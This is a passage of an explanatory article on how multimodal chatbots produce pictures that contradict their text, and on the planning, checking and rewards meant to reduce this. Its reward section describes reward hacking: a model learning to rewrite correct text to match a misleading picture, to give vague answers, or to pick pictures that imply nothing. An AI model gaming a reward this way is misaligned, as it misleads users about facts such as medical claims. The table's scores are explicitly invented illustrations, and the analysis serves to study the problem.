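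The reasoning sometimes made the results worse. A version of BAGEL that trained on the same pictures but drew directly from the prompt, without reasoning, scored 0.475 for lettering. Chen and colleagues found that in a related version that did reason first, the reasoning included all the words the picture was supposed to contain only 36% of the time. That version's image generator received the reasoning but not the prompt, so it couldn't draw words that the reasoning had left out.

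The text in this experiment was BAGEL's reasoning about the picture, not an explanation for a reader, and the reward measured only whether the picture matched the prompt. A developer could use the same procedure with a reward that compares the picture with the text beside it. *SenseNova-U1* (2026) lists rewards for lettering, style and visual quality in its image-generation training. A well-drawn before-and-after picture would do well on all three even if it contradicted the text beside it.

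### Learning from illustrated answers

Models can also learn from examples in which text and pictures alternate, but good examples are scarce. Wang and colleagues assembled 100,000 of them for ILLUME-X. Some consist of video frames with descriptions of what happens in and between them. For others, GPT-5 planned the text and pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro generated the pictures in sequence, following instructions about what to change from one to the next. For a third group, Gemini critiqued a first attempt and guided the revisions. ILLUME-X learned to predict the text, the images and when to switch between them, and its image generator can use all the text before a picture.

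This addresses one cause of contradictions, which is that the image generator never receives the passage. However, descriptions of video frames probably mention absent things as rarely as ordinary captions do, so a model may get little practice choosing pictures for text that denies something.

Xing and colleagues worked around the shortage of illustrated articles by training Wan-Weaver's planner and visualizer separately. The planner learned from articles in which a detailed written description stood in for each picture. The visualizer learned to generate images from descriptions and reference images while the planner stayed fixed. The researchers acknowledge that a written description inevitably loses some of the context, so they also let the visualizer use the planner's internal representation of the surrounding text.

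One advantage of this design is that the planner describes each picture in words before the image is generated. If it writes "the same man, now with thick hair" below "no study has shown that it works", a language model could flag the mismatch at that stage. Xing and colleagues refined some of their training articles for logical consistency, though mainly to fix descriptions that didn't fit together.

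UniWeaver also plans in writing. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write plans for 10,000 requests. Each plan covered what the answer should achieve, the passages, the image prompts and a list of things to check in the pictures. They trained BAGEL on these plans and left its image generation unchanged. With the same planning system, BAGEL's rating for agreement between text and images was 52.5 without this training and 83.7 with it. Better drawing can't explain the increase, so many of the earlier mismatches must have come from poor plans or poor checks.

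### Checking the picture before the user sees it

A chatbot can also check each answer before showing it. Chen and colleagues have BAGEL compare every picture with its list of visible requirements. If the picture fails, BAGEL adds the reasons to the prompt and tries again, at most twice. A repair manual with six pictures could therefore require generating up to 18, plus the checks. UniGen, which Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues describe, generates several candidates for each picture, evaluates them by answering its own questions about them, and keeps the best.

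The benefit of the check alone is unclear. Without extra training, UniWeaver raised BAGEL's overall score from 27.7 to 58.9, but it added planning and checking together. None of the seven variants its developers tested left out only the check.

How much a check helps depends mostly on how many errors it catches. Suppose that 30% of pictures contradict the text, that each new drawing has the same 30% risk, and that the check never rejects a good picture. If it catches every error, a contradiction reaches the user only when all three drawings fail:

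0.3³ = 0.027

or 2.7% of the time. If it catches half the errors, 15% of first drawings are wrong but pass, and another 15% go back for redrawing. The share of contradictions that users see is then

0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15² × 0.3 ≈ 0.18.

This calculation may be optimistic in assuming that half of the wrong pictures are caught. When Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compared their reward with an object detector, counting a reward of at least 0.5 as a pass, more than half of the wrong pictures passed. A generator that ignores "without" will also tend to repeat its mistake, so the second and third drawings may help less than calculated.

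UniWeaver's list contains only things visible in the picture, such as an object or "visible outcome". For the before-and-after hair picture, that outcome is thick hair, so the check would pass the picture and could reject a version in which the man stays bald.

To catch an implied claim, a chatbot could ask a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the text, what the user would conclude from the picture. If that conclusion conflicts with the text, there are three possible repairs:

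- *Redraw.* This suits a cake with unwanted walnuts. A second before-and-after picture would have the same problem as the first, so the chatbot would have to change the prompt, for example to ask for a follicle diagram.
- *Rewrite.* This is right only if the text is wrong, which the chatbot should establish from a source other than its own picture.
- *Omit the picture.* This costs little when the picture was decorative and more when the user wanted to understand bicycle gears.

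Deciding whether to correct the text or the image can be harder than detecting that they conflict. When ChatGPT drew Harry Potter with a sword and wrote that he held a wand, the drawing was right. A chatbot that always changed the image to match its text would have replaced the sword with a wand.

### A reward that subtracts contradictions

Checking every answer is expensive, so a developer might prefer to train the model to produce fewer contradictions. A simple reward for an illustrated answer is

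R = U + aF − bC

where U is usefulness from 0 to 1, F is how well the picture matches its prompt from 0 to 1, and C is 1 if a judge finds a contradiction between text and picture and 0 otherwise. The numbers a and b set the importance of prompt fidelity and of the penalty. The table uses a = 0.5, b = 1 and invented scores for six answers to the question about baldness.

| Text | Picture | U | F | C | R |
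|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No study has shown that it works" | Before and after | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| "No study has shown that it works" | Follicle diagram | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.3 |
| "No study has shown that it works" | Comb | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "No study has shown that it works" | None | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "Results vary from person to person" | Before and after | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
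| "It regrows hair" | Before and after | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

The penalty works on the first answer, lowering its reward from 1.3 to 0.3. But the last answer gets the highest reward even though it is false. Its text and picture agree perfectly, and a judge who doesn't know the research may find a confident, illustrated answer very useful. A model trained on this reward can learn to change its text to match a misleading picture.

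The other answers avoid the penalty in milder ways. "Results vary" is too vague to contradict anything. The comb is easy to draw and implies nothing about the supplement. Its reward is so close to the diagram's that a little noise in the usefulness scores could reverse their order. Leaving out the picture is unattractive here only because a missing picture gets 0 for prompt fidelity. If the developer gave a missing picture full marks for disobeying no prompt, that answer would also get 1.2.

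A larger penalty would not solve any of this. If b were 10, the first answer's reward would fall to −8.7, but the other five answers would keep their rewards because the judge found no contradiction in them.

The developer has to change the other terms. If the usefulness score included factual accuracy, checked against medical sources, the last answer might get a U of 0.1 and a total of 0.6. The score could also require answers to state clearly that evidence is missing, so "results vary" would lose points. To discourage pictures of combs, the score could give credit for a picture only if it helps people answer questions about the subject. The developer could also apply the contradiction penalty only to the image loss, so that it doesn't directly affect how the model learns to write. This protects a correct sentence, but if the sentence is wrong, the model learns to draw pictures that support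 it.

The reward also depends on which judge measures C. AI judges that attend more to the text than to the picture will miss some contradictions, and a model will tend to learn which kinds are not penalized. A model that judges its own answers may do even worse. If it has learned that the supplement works, it may say so in the text, show it in the picture and find nothing wrong. A separate judge helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the model's, and models trained on similar data may well share some mistakes.

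### Depicted content and implied claims

UniCorn, UniWeaver and Meta's joint training all focus on what a picture shows. One of UniCorn's ten categories covers changes over time, and its judging criteria include a "logical progression of states". Images of a man who is bald and then has thick hair meet that criterion very well.

Their evaluations have the same focus. Han and colleagues report benchmark scores for prompt fidelity, world knowledge and image understanding. The alignment rating that Chen and colleagues used for UniWeaver could cover implied contradictions, but it doesn't count them separately. Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues asked people whether each of 300 pictures matched its prompt. None of these evaluations measured what viewers believed after seeing a picture beside a text, so the gains don't show whether fewer people would believe that the supplement works.

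A developer could train a judge on viewers' conclusions and use it to set C. Each training example would contain a question, an illustrated answer and the share of viewers who drew a given conclusion from it. With 2,000 answers and 20 viewers for each, that would take 40,000 responses, or 80,000 if every answer also had a control picture. With only 20 viewers, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, but a judge trained on thousands of answers can average out much of that error. The developer would still need to test the judge on new answers with new viewers, particularly after using it to train a chatbot, because the chatbot may have learned to produce pictures that mislead people in ways the judge doesn't predict.
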